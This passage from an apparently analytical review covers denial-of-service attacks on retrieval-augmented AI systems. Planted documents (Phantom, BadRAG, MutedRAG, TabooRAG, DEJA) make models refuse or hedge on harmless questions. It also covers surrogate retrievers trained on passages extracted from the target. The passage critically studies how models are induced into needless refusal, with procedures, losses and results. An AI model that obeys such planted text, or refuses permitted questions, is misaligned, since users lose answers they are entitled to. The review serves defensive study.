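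Even these low rates may overstate how well the optimisation transferred. Blockers optimised for other models jammed 1% to 16% of queries with Llama-2-7b and 0% to 8% with Mistral. A document containing only the query jammed 17% to 20% with Llama-2-7b and 7% to 10% with Mistral, although on a smaller sample. For these two models, the optimised tokens seem to have added nothing to the effect of the copied query.

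Jailbreaks transfer between models better than optimised blockers do, perhaps because the attacker controls more of the prompt. Shafran and colleagues expect that optimising a blocker against several models would improve transfer, as it does for jailbreaks, but they did not test this. Until someone does, the optimised method requires direct access to the target or good knowledge of the model it runs. A blocker written as an instruction does not have this problem, since its wording isn't fitted to any one model.

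Attacking a proprietary model directly worked better than transferring blockers to it. Shafran and colleagues ran the search against three such models, with ten queries each and the "not enough information" refusal as the target. They jammed three queries with GPT-4o mini, one with GPT-4o and three with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack was therefore possible on commercial models of the time, but the samples are too small to show which model is more resistant. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three out of ten, and under 1% to about 45% for one out of ten. To save money, the researchers stopped each search after 50 rounds without improvement instead of 100, so a longer search might have jammed more queries.

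All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The experiments show that one document can jam a system and that its wording causes the jamming, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for a system built today.

### Jamming every query on a topic

A blocker that begins with an exact query is little use to an attacker who wants to suppress all questions about a company. Two studies from the same months of 2024 addressed this by tying the attack to a trigger, a word or topic that appears in many queries. Both assume the attacker has white-box access to the retriever.

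Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, add one document that the retriever should return whenever a query contains the trigger, and otherwise not. Their work is sometimes useful to read as a white-box precursor, but each of the two groups describes the other's paper as concurrent. If $s(q,d)$ is the retrieval score, t the trigger and $q_i \oplus t$ an ordinary query with the trigger appended, they choose the document's retrieval part to minimise

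$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(q_i,d)-s(q_i\oplus t,\,d)\big]$$

The loss falls when the document's score drops for ordinary queries or rises for queries with the trigger. An attacker with access to the retriever's parameters can calculate which token swaps are likely to lower the loss. This optimisation is necessary because a document that just repeated the trigger never reached the top five.

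The rest of the document contains a command and, for some goals, a string optimised with access to the language model. The command alone was enough to make the system refuse. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that refusal is an easier goal than others because RAG systems already tend to decline when uncertain. Their refusal attack therefore combines an instruction of the kind Shafran and colleagues tested with a much more flexible way of getting it retrieved.

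They tested three brand names as triggers, each with 25 MS-MARCO queries that naturally contained it, and repeated each test three times. Their attack success rate is the share of all these queries that the system refused, including those it would have refused anyway, so it needs to be compared with the refusal rate without an attack.

| Model | Refused without an attack | Refused with the attack |
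|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51–52% | 87–93% |
| Gemma-7B | 49–57% | 67–85% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13–33% | 88–100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7–19% | 75–93% |

For one trigger, Gemma-7B refused 57.3% of the queries before the attack and 66.7% after it. Although the success rate was two thirds, the attack may have jammed as few as 22% of the queries that the model had answered (9.4 of 42.7 percentage points). With Vicuna-7B, the same trigger raised refusals from 16% to 100%, so the attack jammed every query that the model had answered.

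Chaudhari and colleagues attacked two larger models whose parameters they could not access, and report refusals for 51% to 68% of queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4. They give no refusal rates without an attack for either model, and given the table above, some of the GPT-4 refusals may have been ordinary ones. They also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions from a user's own files, without knowing which retriever it used. Those tests tried to produce biased opinions and leak documents, so they confirm that an attacker's document can get into a commercial system's prompt but don't measure refusals.

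In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cover a whole topic with ten passages. A topic such as a political party has many associated words, and a single passage can't easily resemble queries containing any of them. They optimise one passage for each word, group the passages whose embeddings are close, and optimise a merged passage for each group. With Contriever as the retriever and Natural Questions as the question set, at least one of the ten merged passages ranked first for 98.2% of queries containing a trigger word, compared with 29.6% for ten passages made without merging. With DPR, the dense retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues, the figure for merged passages was only 13.9%.

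For the jamming part, Xue and colleagues use passages stating that the context is private, which lead the model to refuse because of its privacy training, without any instruction to do so. GPT-4 refused 72% to 75% of queries with a trigger, depending on the question set, Llama-2-7b 83% to 87%, and Claude 3 Opus 98% to nearly 100%. Without the attack, all three refused fewer than 0.3%. Given a plain instruction to ignore the context, GPT-4 refused only 2.4% of the time, so it seems to have resisted direct commands in this study, as it mostly did in *Phantom*. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) later built another denial-of-service attack that works by triggering a model's guardrails.

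These rates look much better than those of Shafran and colleagues, but the test was easier in some respects. The attacker had full access to the retriever and could insert ten passages instead of one. For the three question sets, Xue and colleagues also added trigger words at random to existing questions, so these queries differ from ordinary ones more than a real user's would. They describe ten passages as 0.04% of the collection. That is correct for SQuAD, which has 23,215 passages, but the share would be about a hundred times smaller for Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million.

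Shafran and colleagues tried a similar handwritten claim of privacy with only one document and found it "completely ineffective". They argue that such passages must dominate the retrieved results to work. This is plausible and would explain why extra documents helped in *BadRAG* but hurt in their own experiment, where the blockers did not all make the same claim. But the retrieval figures in *BadRAG* count queries that returned at least one planted passage, not how many planted passages reached the model together. Differences in the prompt could also account for part of the gap. An experiment that varied only the number of identical privacy claims in the prompt would settle the question.

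### Natural-looking and universal blockers

The optimised blockers read as gibberish, so Shafran and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could produce one that looks normal to both people and automatic filters, contains no command and is written without an auxiliary model. Each of their three methods fails at least one of these conditions. An obvious next step is to penalise unnatural text during the search, but this would leave fewer tokens to choose from and might lower the jamming rate.

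They also ask whether universal blockers exist, meaning documents that jam an entire class of queries and not just different wordings of one query. *Phantom* and *BadRAG* partly achieve this, since one or a few documents cover every query with a given trigger. But both rely on white-box access to the retriever, and *Phantom* also relies on an explicit command. None of the three studies produced a universal blocker using only the system's replies.

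Shafran and colleagues tested blockers under conditions that favour the attacker. They allowed unlimited queries, while many real services would cut off an account long before its five-thousandth attempt. They also optimised and tested each blocker on the same collection. In practice, other people keep adding documents, and a blocker tuned to work alongside four particular texts may fail when one of them changes.

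## Blockers that exploit a model's caution

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests and to avoid asserting what they can't support. Four research groups have argued that attackers can exploit this training with a document that makes a harmless question look dangerous or its answer look disputed. Their premises are that a model refuses when the retrieved text looks risky, that it hedges when its sources seem to conflict, and that models from different developers do so in much the same circumstances. This similarity would let an attacker tune a document on their own model and use it against a system they have never queried.

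### Safety scores and jamming rates

Shafran and colleagues compared their jamming rates with published safety rankings, including DecodingTrust, a benchmark of how trustworthy language models are. Models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to jam. They consider this unsurprising, since jamming exploits a model's tendency to refuse queries it classifies as unsafe.

A handful of models from 2023 and 2024 can't support much more than that. The main experiments used six models, and with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The six also aren't independent, because three are Llama models and two are Vicuna models, which descend from an earlier Llama. If we count families instead, there are only three, and they would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

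The model families also differ in ways other than their safety training. On Natural Questions with Contriever, optimised blockers worked better on the Llama models than on Vicuna and Mistral, while plain instructions worked about equally well on both groups. This result fits the claim, because an instruction relies on the model's obedience rather than its caution. But it would also fit if odd token strings confused Llama models more. Testing one model before and after safety training would separate the two explanations.

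### Harmful questions as blockers

In MutedRAG, an attack by Suo and colleagues, the planted document contains a question that no aligned model should answer. They drew these questions at random from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. If the model responds to the planted question, it refuses, even though the user asked about something harmless, such as a hotel inspection.

A harmful question on its own may have little effect, because the model can ignore it and answer the user's question from the other passages. Suo and colleagues therefore surround it with an instruction to disregard the earlier material and respond to the new question. In the black-box version, the document opens with a copy of the target query so that the document is retrieved, and the attacker needs no access to the retriever or the language model.

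They discarded queries that the system did not answer even without an attack. This left 2,995 to 6,070 targets per question set, far more than in most studies of jamming. The table shows the share of these queries that the black-box attack blocked using one document per query.

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 91% | 63% | 65% |
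| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 48% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 93% | 41% | 43% |
| Vicuna-33B | 65% | 32% | 26% |
| Gemini (a December 2024 version) | 91% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |

Larger Vicuna models were harder to block than smaller ones on every question set. Suo and colleagues suggest that stronger models focus more on the user's question and less on the planted text.

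They also claim that one document can block several queries, but only when the attacker has white-box access to the retriever. The attacker groups target queries with similar embeddings and starts a document from each group's central query. A search then adjusts the opening words to bring the document closer to the whole group, while a language model scores how natural the text reads.

How much this saves depends on the question set. On HotpotQA, 785 documents reached about 98% of the 4,232 target queries, or more than five queries per document. The reported figures imply about 1.4 queries per document on Natural Questions and barely more than one on MS-MARCO.

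The rates are weaker evidence for the first premise than they appear. Suo and colleagues count both "I don't know" answers and safety refusals as successes, so the rates don't measure how often the model's safety training caused the failure. The attack also works only if the model obeys the instruction to change the subject. A harmless question in the same wrapper would be a useful control, because a model that answered it would also leave the user's own question unanswered.

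Results on newer models suggest that the attack depends heavily on the model obeying the blocker document. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the black-box attack on nine models. On Natural Questions it blocked 74.8% of queries with Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, but no more than 19.7% with any of the other eight, and 5.6% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 presumably still refuses harmful requests from users, so it is probably just less likely to take up a question it finds in a document.

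### Inventing a risk around the question

Li and colleagues designed an attack, TabooRAG, that makes a user's question look risky without changing the question itself. The blocker document links the subject of the question to a fabricated danger, which may be physical harm, discrimination or a legal restriction, but gives the model no instructions. For the Lindenhof query, it might claim that nobody may lawfully disclose the inspection result.

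The attacker builds the document on a simulated RAG system and never queries the target. One language model, the attacker model, does the writing. For each query, the procedure is as follows:

1. The attacker model writes four passages to stand in for the documents that the real system might retrieve. Two of them answer the query, not necessarily correctly, and two discuss the topic without answering.
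2. It summarises the query as a topic, an intent and a few keywords, and looks up which kinds of risk caused refusals for similar queries. This library of strategies starts empty and grows with each success.
3. It chooses or invents a strategy and writes a document that opens with a paraphrase of the query.
4. A surrogate retriever ranks the document against the four passages. If three or more of them score higher, the attacker model tries again.
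5. A surrogate language model answers the query from all five texts, and a judge model decides whether it refused. If it answered, the attacker model gets a record of the failure and tries again.

If C is the set of four passages and s the similarity score, the search accepts a document d when V(d) = 1:

$$V(d)=\mathbb{1}\Big[\big|\{c\in C:\,s(q,c)>s(q,d)\}\big|<3\Big]\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the surrogate model refuses}\big]$$

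Checking the rank first saves money because it is much cheaper than having a language model write an answer. The procedure averaged nine language model calls per query, compared with 3,913 when Li and colleagues reproduced the hill-climbing search for optimised blockers.

With GPT-5.2 as the target, removing the library cut the share of blocked Natural Questions queries from 76.3% to 46.3%. A library that GPT-5.2 had built on HotpotQA also improved the results of five weaker attacker models on Natural Questions by 8 to 14 percentage points. The strategies therefore work on more than one set of questions, and an attacker can reuse a library that someone else built.

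### Results on nine models

In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and judged the replies, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the surrogate model, and the target system used Contriever with k = 5. Li and colleagues sampled 200 queries from each question set and excluded those that a model failed to answer without an attack. The table gives the share of the remaining Natural Questions queries that each attack blocked, with no filter on the added documents.

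| Target model | Optimised blocker | MutedRAG | Safety warning (SafeRAG) | TabooRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7% | 74.8% | 40.8% | 61.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.4% | 8.7% | 38.4% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.9% | 19.7% | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.8% | 7.5% | 41.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.8% | 13.1% | 38.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 35.2% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.7% | 19.5% | 37.6% | 81.2% |
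| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 11.4% | 35.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 76.3% |

The fourth column comes from SafeRAG, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on RAG systems. Its attack tells the model to refuse and adds a query-specific warning that the retrieved context is distorted. On HotpotQA, where the retriever always returned the warning, the attack blocked 82% to 99% of queries and beat TabooRAG on eight of the nine models. On Natural Questions with GPT-5.2, the retriever returned the warning for only 36% of queries, so the attack's weak result there is mostly due to retrieval failures.

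TabooRAG had the highest blocking rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and question set. It blocked 68.5% of MS-MARCO queries and 94.5% of HotpotQA queries with GPT-5.2, and 59.6% and 61.1% respectively with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The optimised blockers stopped 19% to 28% of queries on the same models and question sets, although the attacker had tuned them on the target itself.

These comparisons come from the group that designed the winning attack, and some of the samples are small. Judging by the fractions in their results, GPT-5.2 answered only about 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions before the attack, so the 94.5% was measured on a system that already declined most questions. The judging seems reliable, since people who checked 17,300 of the verdicts on TabooRAG found error rates below 1%.

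### Whether the invented risk causes the refusal

When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the 600 queries, it placed 508 of them far from any sensitive or risky topic. The rest were mostly medical and health questions from MS-MARCO. TabooRAG therefore doesn't depend on questions that a cautious model might have refused anyway.

TabooRAG doesn't depend on crowding out the evidence either. In one test on Natural Questions, Li and colleagues added all the passages known to answer the query to the retrieved documents. TabooRAG still blocked 77.8% of queries with GPT-5.2 and 59.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also tested a version of PoisonedRAG that aims for a refusal and adds five documents per query. Its block rate with GPT-5.2 fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, so it had worked mainly by crowding out the evidence.

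The prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if they could not find an answer, and Li and colleagues count that reply as a successful attack. To find out why models gave it, they took 212 such replies and repeated the queries without that instruction. The model explicitly refused in 206 cases, so they interpret the original replies as safety refusals that used the prompt's wording. This evidence is weaker if the judge used the same definition as elsewhere in the paper, where saying it is unable to answer also counts as a refusal, because a model that merely lacked information would then be counted as refusing too.

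Li and colleagues also looked inside five open models. Earlier research had found that a model's internal activations shift in a consistent direction when it refuses. If $h_x$ is the activation vector for the last token of prompt x, $\bar h_0$ the average for neutral prompts, and v a unit vector pointing from typical compliance towards typical refusal, then

$$p_x=(h_x-\bar h_0)\cdot v$$

measures how far prompt x moves the model towards refusing. They calibrated this score on 100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, so that zero marked even odds between the two groups.

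On Llama-3-8B, prompts containing MutedRAG documents or SafeRAG's warnings came close to the refusal boundary or crossed it. On newer, more capable models, these prompts looked more like harmless requests, while many TabooRAG prompts stayed on the refusal side in all five models. SafeRAG's warnings still blocked at least 94% of HotpotQA queries on all five. The newer models were probably obeying the instruction to refuse, without treating the question as dangerous.

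TabooRAG thus provides the best support for the first premise, since its documents contain no command and models still refuse when good evidence is present. It doesn't show that safety training causes the refusals. A person with no such training might also hesitate to repeat something that a seemingly official record calls confidential, and a model could have learned the same habit from ordinary text.

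### Do models share their reasons for refusing?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success on unfamiliar systems to "alignment homogeneity". By this they mean that different models respond to overlapping sets of risks and use overlapping criteria to refuse.

Their first piece of evidence is that the documents transfer between models. On Natural Questions, they tuned documents on each of the nine models and tried them on the other eight. Between 42% and 85% of the queries went unanswered, depending on the pair of models. Documents tuned on the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of queries with GPT-5.2. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, by contrast, optimised blockers tuned on one open model jammed at most 19% of queries with another.

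GPT-5.2 may not have been a fully independent target, since it had also written the documents. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, with DeepSeek-V3.2 still the surrogate, the rate with GPT-5.2 as the target fell from 76.3% to 60.2%. That is still far above the rates of the older attacks, and it better indicates what an attacker without access to the target model could achieve.

A high transfer rate could arise even if models refused independently of each other, provided each refused often. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the same documents blocked the same queries in different models. For each model, they shuffled the successful blocks among the queries 10,000 times, keeping the total unchanged, to see how much agreement chance would produce. The actual agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shuffled results almost never exceeded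 0.02.

If two models each refused 70% of queries independently, they would give the same outcome on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). A kappa of 0.25 would raise that agreement to about 68%, so the models would still differ on nearly a third of queries.

Models from different developers also tend to refuse on the same queries. When a model refused on one query but not on another, the refusal rate among models from other families was higher for the first query in about 80% of cases. This pattern held when Li and colleagues kept only one model per family and when they left out the surrogate model. A predictor that used only the words and two-word phrases in the query and document did no better than chance within a given model and question set.

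Shared refusal criteria could explain this, but some queries may also be easier to block whatever the model. All nine models received the same blocker and the same other passages, and any model would have been easier to block where those passages barely supported an answer. Some of the fabricated risks were probably also more convincing than others. The tests rule out chance and obvious vocabulary as explanations, but they don't control for the strength of the evidence. Repeating the analysis only on queries with equally good evidence would help separate these explanations.

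The kinds of risk that worked are consistent with either explanation. On MS-MARCO, which has many practical and medical questions, the successful documents relied mostly on the risk of physical harm, and the mix of strategies was similar across the target models. On HotpotQA, whose questions are often about named people and organisations, legal and privacy risks worked more often. The type of question therefore seems to determine which risk is plausible, whichever model is answering.

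The nine models come from six families and date from 2024 to the first half of 2026. None is from Anthropic, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's models share the weakness.

### Evasion without refusal

The second premise, that models hedge when sources conflict, underlies the soft failures described by Zhang and colleagues. They define a soft failure by three properties:

- **Linguistic fluency:** the reply reads normally.
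- **Topical engagement:** it discusses the subject and gives relevant background, as if retrieval had worked.
- **Substantive evasion:** it dilutes any firm conclusion with invented ambiguity or competing alternatives, so that the user can't act on it.

The DEJA attack uses a document with three parts. The first is a copy of the query, which helps the document get retrieved. The second, called the hook, contains more vocabulary from the topic and a first hint that the matter is complicated. The third, called the payload, gives the model a reason to avoid giving a definite answer.

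A language model first chooses one of six general reasons to suit the query. The payload can claim that sources conflict, or that the answer is a matter of opinion, is subject to procedural restrictions, depends on hidden factors, is incompletely documented, or differs for each user. Only the first claim directly tests the premise about conflicting sources.

Recording only whether a model refused or answered is too coarse a measure for an attack meant to make replies vague. Zhang and colleagues instead use GPT-4.1 mini to give each reply an Answer Utility Score from 1 to 5. The score is based on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is new information rather than padding.

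| Score | Type of reply |
|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.0 | Answers the question, with little or no padding |
| 3.6 to 3.9 | Relevant, but imprecise or missing an important detail |
| 2.0 to 3.5 | Soft failure: fluent and on topic, without committing to the key fact |
| 1.0 to 1.9 | Hard failure: refuses or reports too little information |

The attacker then improves the payload by an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of texts and produces new ones from the best. Each payload goes to the language model under attack together with the query and the hook, and the judge scores the reply. The search aims for a score of 3, in the soft-failure range. If u is the score, the payload's fitness is

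$$F(u)=\frac{1}{w\,|u-3|+0.01},\qquad w=\begin{cases}1.5 & \text{if } u>3.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A payload that produces a vague reply scored 2.8 has a fitness of 4.76. One that produces a refusal scored 1.5 has a fitness of 0.66, and one that still allows a good answer scored 4.5 has a fitness of 0.44. The extra weight w makes a full answer the worst outcome for the attacker.

In each generation, a language model edits a payload slightly, merges two, writes one that takes a new approach, or corrects a failed one using the judge's explanation of why it failed. The search keeps five payloads and runs for at most ten generations. On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, it took 3.7 generations and less than two and a half minutes on average.

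### How often DEJA works

Zhang and colleagues started with 100 queries from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA (questions about finance), and kept only those whose original reply scored at least 4. During the attack they retrieved six documents instead of five, so that the blocker didn't displace any evidence. Any drop in the score therefore comes from the blocker's content, not from a missing passage.

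For comparison, they adapted three older attacks to aim for soft failures. The results below are for Natural Questions, with Llama-2-7B and the GTR-base retriever.

| Attack | Soft failures | Hard failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be evasive | 41.55% | 30.43% |
| Optimised blocker | 39.00% | 33.33% |
| PoisonedRAG procedure | 64.74% | 5.80% |
| DEJA | 92.27% | 0.97% |

The comparison is a little uneven. These older methods had different goals, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The rates for optimised blockers also appear to be shares of all 100 queries, while DEJA's are shares of the 69 that passed the filter.

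DEJA caused soft failures for 80% to 98% of queries across all three question sets with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The rates were highest on FiQA, but even the plain instruction caused soft failures for 68% to 89% of queries there. Models tend to qualify their answers to questions about money, so an attacker needs less skill to get a qualified answer. Hard failures were rare except on HotpotQA, where they reached 14%.

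Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time on HotpotQA, again with Llama-2-7B and GTR-base.

| Version | Soft failures | Hard failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 80.77% | 12.82% |
| No choice of reason to suit the query | 67.95% | 7.69% |
| No hook | 70.51% | 24.36% |
| No correction from the judge's feedback | 79.49% | 10.26% |
| No evolutionary search | 73.08% | 11.54% |
| No copy of the query | 74.36% | 0.00% |

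The hook seems to keep replies from turning into refusals, since hard failures nearly doubled without it. Without the search, a payload written in one attempt still caused soft failures for 73% of queries, and removing the judge's corrections lowered the soft-failure rate by only about one percentage point. An attacker could therefore cause most of these soft failures with a single well-chosen passage and no feedback from the target.

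### DEJA on other models

Documents tuned on Llama-2-7B transferred well to other models. They caused soft failures for 92% of queries with Mistral-7B, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Claude model was the most resistant overall, and even documents tuned on it succeeded only 58% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three open models with more recent safety training than Llama-2. On Natural Questions, the soft-failure rate was 84% with Llama-3-8B, but 54% with Qwen2.5-7B and 53% with Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA, the rates for the two Qwen models were 44% and 41%. If safety training in general caused the weakness, we might expect these models to do no better than Llama-2. The results suggest that the details of the training, or some other difference between the models, affect the failure rate.

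The documents don't isolate the effect of conflicting sources either. One published example invents an institution that reports contradictory records, but it also includes guidance on how responses should reflect the uncertainty. That guidance is close to an instruction, even though it reads like ordinary prose. A document that only reported a conflict, without describing how to respond, would test the second premise more cleanly.

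### Telling evasion from proper caution

A language model can score how informative a reply is, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the caution was warranted. If historians really disagreed about an event, an honest summary of the dispute could also score 3. Zhang and colleagues can attribute the vagueness to the attack only because they know the system gave a useful answer before they added the document, a comparison that an operator reading a single reply can't make.

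Blocked replies can still contain some of the evidence. In the published example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The original reply names Bass Lake in California. After the attack, the reply still mentions Bass Lake, but it adds two other lakes and advises the user to consult several sources, so the user no longer gets a definite answer. The blocked reply scored 2.8.

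To check GPT-4.1 mini's scoring, Zhang and colleagues had four graduate students in language processing rate 50 replies from each question set by the same rubric, without knowing which documents came from an attack. The students classed 96.5% of the Natural Questions replies as soft failures, and the model classed 94%. On the other sets, the two rates differed by less than two percentage points, and the students' and model's individual scores correlated at about 0.8. This shows that GPT-4.1 mini applies the rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric identifies unjustified caution, because the students used the same definition.

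The choice of judge made more difference. On one set of Natural Questions replies, GPT-4.1 mini classified 90.9% as soft failures, Qwen3-235B 89.4%, Llama-3-70B 83.7% and GPT-4.1 80.8%. GPT-4.1 mini had also guided the search, so the attack may have partly adapted to that judge. A ten-point drop wouldn't close the gap to the older attacks, but it is larger than some of the differences between versions of DEJA.

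The line between soft and hard failures is also uncertain. A refusal classifier from JailbreakBench flagged almost none of the replies as refusals, although up to 14% of the HotpotQA replies had utility scores in the hard-failure range. That range includes polite reports of missing information, which the classifier may have counted as answers.

In an ablation without the copied query, the retriever returned DEJA's document for 71% of queries, yet 74% of the replies counted as soft failures. Unless the two figures cover different sets of queries, some replies counted as soft failures even though the prompt contained no planted document. Scoring the unattacked system a second time would show how often that happens by chance, and adding questions with disputed answers would show how often the score counts justified hedging as a failure.

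## Surrogate retrievers

Attackers who want to get a document into the top-k results, or keep it out, usually can't see the retrieval scores. To test an edit, they have to wait for the operator to re-index the collection and then query the system. A surrogate retriever, a stand-in for the hidden retriever that attackers can inspect, makes this easier in two ways.

The attacker can test any number of edits on the surrogate for free, and the operator never sees the failed attempts. The surrogate also supplies gradients, which show how quickly the retrieval score would change if the numbers in a token's vector moved slightly. The attacker can use them to calculate which word swaps are likely to help instead of trying swaps at random. *Phantom* and *BadRAG* used gradients from the real retriever. With a surrogate, the attacker calculates gradients on the surrogate instead and hopes the finished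 edit transfers, meaning it has a similar effect on the real retriever.

A surrogate retriever can't predict whether the language model will refuse, so it helps only with the part of a blocker document that gets the document retrieved.

### Three kinds of stand-in

The easiest surrogate to obtain is an off-the-shelf embedding model, which requires no contact with the target. It works to the extent that it scores texts as the target's retriever does. Different retrievers' scores often partly agree because developers train many of them on the same data, such as MS-MARCO.

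An attacker can also train a surrogate to imitate the target's rankings. This should bring the surrogate closer to the target, but the attacker first has to collect the target's results for hundreds or thousands of queries.

The third option is to simulate a whole RAG system, as TabooRAG does with invented passages and a surrogate language model. The attacker can then test the attack from query to refusal. The simulation doesn't have to match the target's retriever closely if the document would rank well with almost any retriever.

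### Training a copy

Imitation attacks differ in their details but follow the same basic procedure:

1. Send queries to the target and record the passages it returns, in order if possible.
2. For each query, pair a passage that the target preferred with one or more that it rejected. A rejected passage may come from lower on the list or from elsewhere in the collection.
3. Train the surrogate to score the preferred passage above the rejected ones.
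4. Compare the surrogate's top results with the target's.

The attacker uses the target's choice as the label, even when that choice is a mistake, and so doesn't need to know whether a passage really answers the query.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, and Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Saboteur*, both train their surrogates with a contrastive loss. For a query q, a preferred passage $d^+$ and rejected passages $d^-_j$, its standard form is

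$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_j e^{s(q,d^-_j)}}$$

where s is the surrogate's score. Training minimises the average of L over all examples. Both papers print the formula with plain scores instead of exponentials, but the exponentials keep the fraction between 0 and 1 even when a score is negative.

Suppose the target returns the report on the Lindenhof's failed inspection (document A), but not the passages about the hotel's breakfast (C) or the town swimming pool (D). An untrained surrogate might give too much weight to the hotel's name and rank the breakfast passage first. With made-up scores, a successful round of training could look like this:

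| Passage | Score before | Share of the sum before | Score after | Share of the sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 1 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| C (rejected) | 2 | 67% | 1 | 24% |
| D (rejected) | 0 | 9% | 0 | 9% |

Before training, the sum is e¹ + e² + e⁰ = 2.72 + 7.39 + 1 = 11.11, and A's share is 2.72 / 11.11, or 0.245. The loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. After training, A's share is 0.665 and the loss is 0.41.

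The derivative of the loss with respect to a rejected passage's score equals that passage's share of the sum. Before training, the loss therefore pushes the breakfast passage's score down about seven times as strongly as the swimming pool passage's. Attackers look for hard negatives, which are rejected passages that the surrogate still scores highly, because training on a random unrelated passage changes the surrogate very little.

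### From search rankers to RAG systems

Surrogate retrievers come from attacks on search engines. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to raise a document's rank by replacing a few of its words with synonyms. The attacker sees the positions of the top results but not their scores. The attacker queries the target, treats its top results as relevant, and trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate's gradients show which words in the document matter most and in which direction to move them. The attacker then swaps in the synonym closest to that direction and keeps it only if the document's rank improves.

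Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, make fuller use of the ranked list by training their surrogate on pairs of passages in which one ranks above the other. They add a short text, called a trigger, to the passage instead of replacing words. On a standard test of search quality, the surrogate scored 89.9 and the target 90.1. The surrogate also shared 77.2% of the target's top ten results, which is a more informative comparison because two rankers can score equally well and still prefer different passages. The triggers raised the rank of nearly 98% of passages that started between 995th and 1,000th place, and moved nearly 40% into the top 100.

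Moving a document from 995th to 100th place would have no effect on a RAG system that reads five documents. The attacker in *Order-Disorder* may also have a small part of the target's training data, which would make imitation easier. Both attacks assume that the target shows its ranked results, as a search engine does, but many RAG systems show only the answer.

Chen and colleagues get around this by asking the system to copy out the passages it was given. When they tried this on ChatGPT with web search in March 2025, it reproduced text that exactly matched the pages it cited. They use the revealed passages as preferred examples, and take the rejected examples from lower in the revealed list and from passages the untrained surrogate ranks highly.

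Chen and colleagues tested the attack on their own RAG system with four retrievers and k = 3. The collection had about 500,000 documents, and the whole dataset had about 500 queries, so the imitation can't have needed many more than that. After training, the surrogates shared 57% to 63% of the targets' top ten results. This is less impressive because the surrogate was a ranking model already trained on MS-MARCO, the source of the imitation queries. They don't report the overlap before imitation, so we can't tell how much of it the imitation produced.

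Their comparison of attacks with and without imitation is more useful. They added a trigger of about 15 tokens to 3 to 10 documents that took the desired side on a controversial topic, and counted an attack as successful when the answer moved towards that side. The figures below are averages of attacks in favour and against, and all used Llama-3-8B as the language model.

| Target retriever | Extra share of the top three, without imitation | With imitation | Answers shifted, without imitation | With imitation |
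|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 29 points | 37 points | 42% | 53% |
| Co-Condenser | 15 points | 22 points | 22% | 38% |
| ANCE | 27 points | 36 points | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 9 points | 14 points | 23% | 35% |

Imitation helped with every retriever, but an untrained surrogate usually achieved more than half of the effect. Each attack covered only 30 topics per side, so a single topic changes a side's success rate by 3.3 percentage points. Some answers also change by chance. When Chen and colleagues asked a system that had not been attacked the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of the answers changed enough to count as successes.

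The newest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, was the hardest to manipulate, although the surrogate matched it about as well as it matched the others. It may be less sensitive to a few added words. An attacker can therefore copy a retriever accurately and still find little to exploit.

### A closer match from 20 samples

Song and colleagues describe an attacker who learns only from the final top-k passages. They obtain these much as Chen and colleagues do, by instructing the system to output its passages instead of an answer. They also ask for the passages in order and use that order in training, even though their stated attacker doesn't know exact ranks.

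The main addition is a second round of training. The first round uses 6,837 queries and compares retrieved passages with random ones. The second uses only 20 samples but makes much harder comparisons, using passages that the partly trained surrogate ranks in its top 20 but the target leaves out of its top three. The surrogate is trained to score these passages below the retrieved ones and above random ones.

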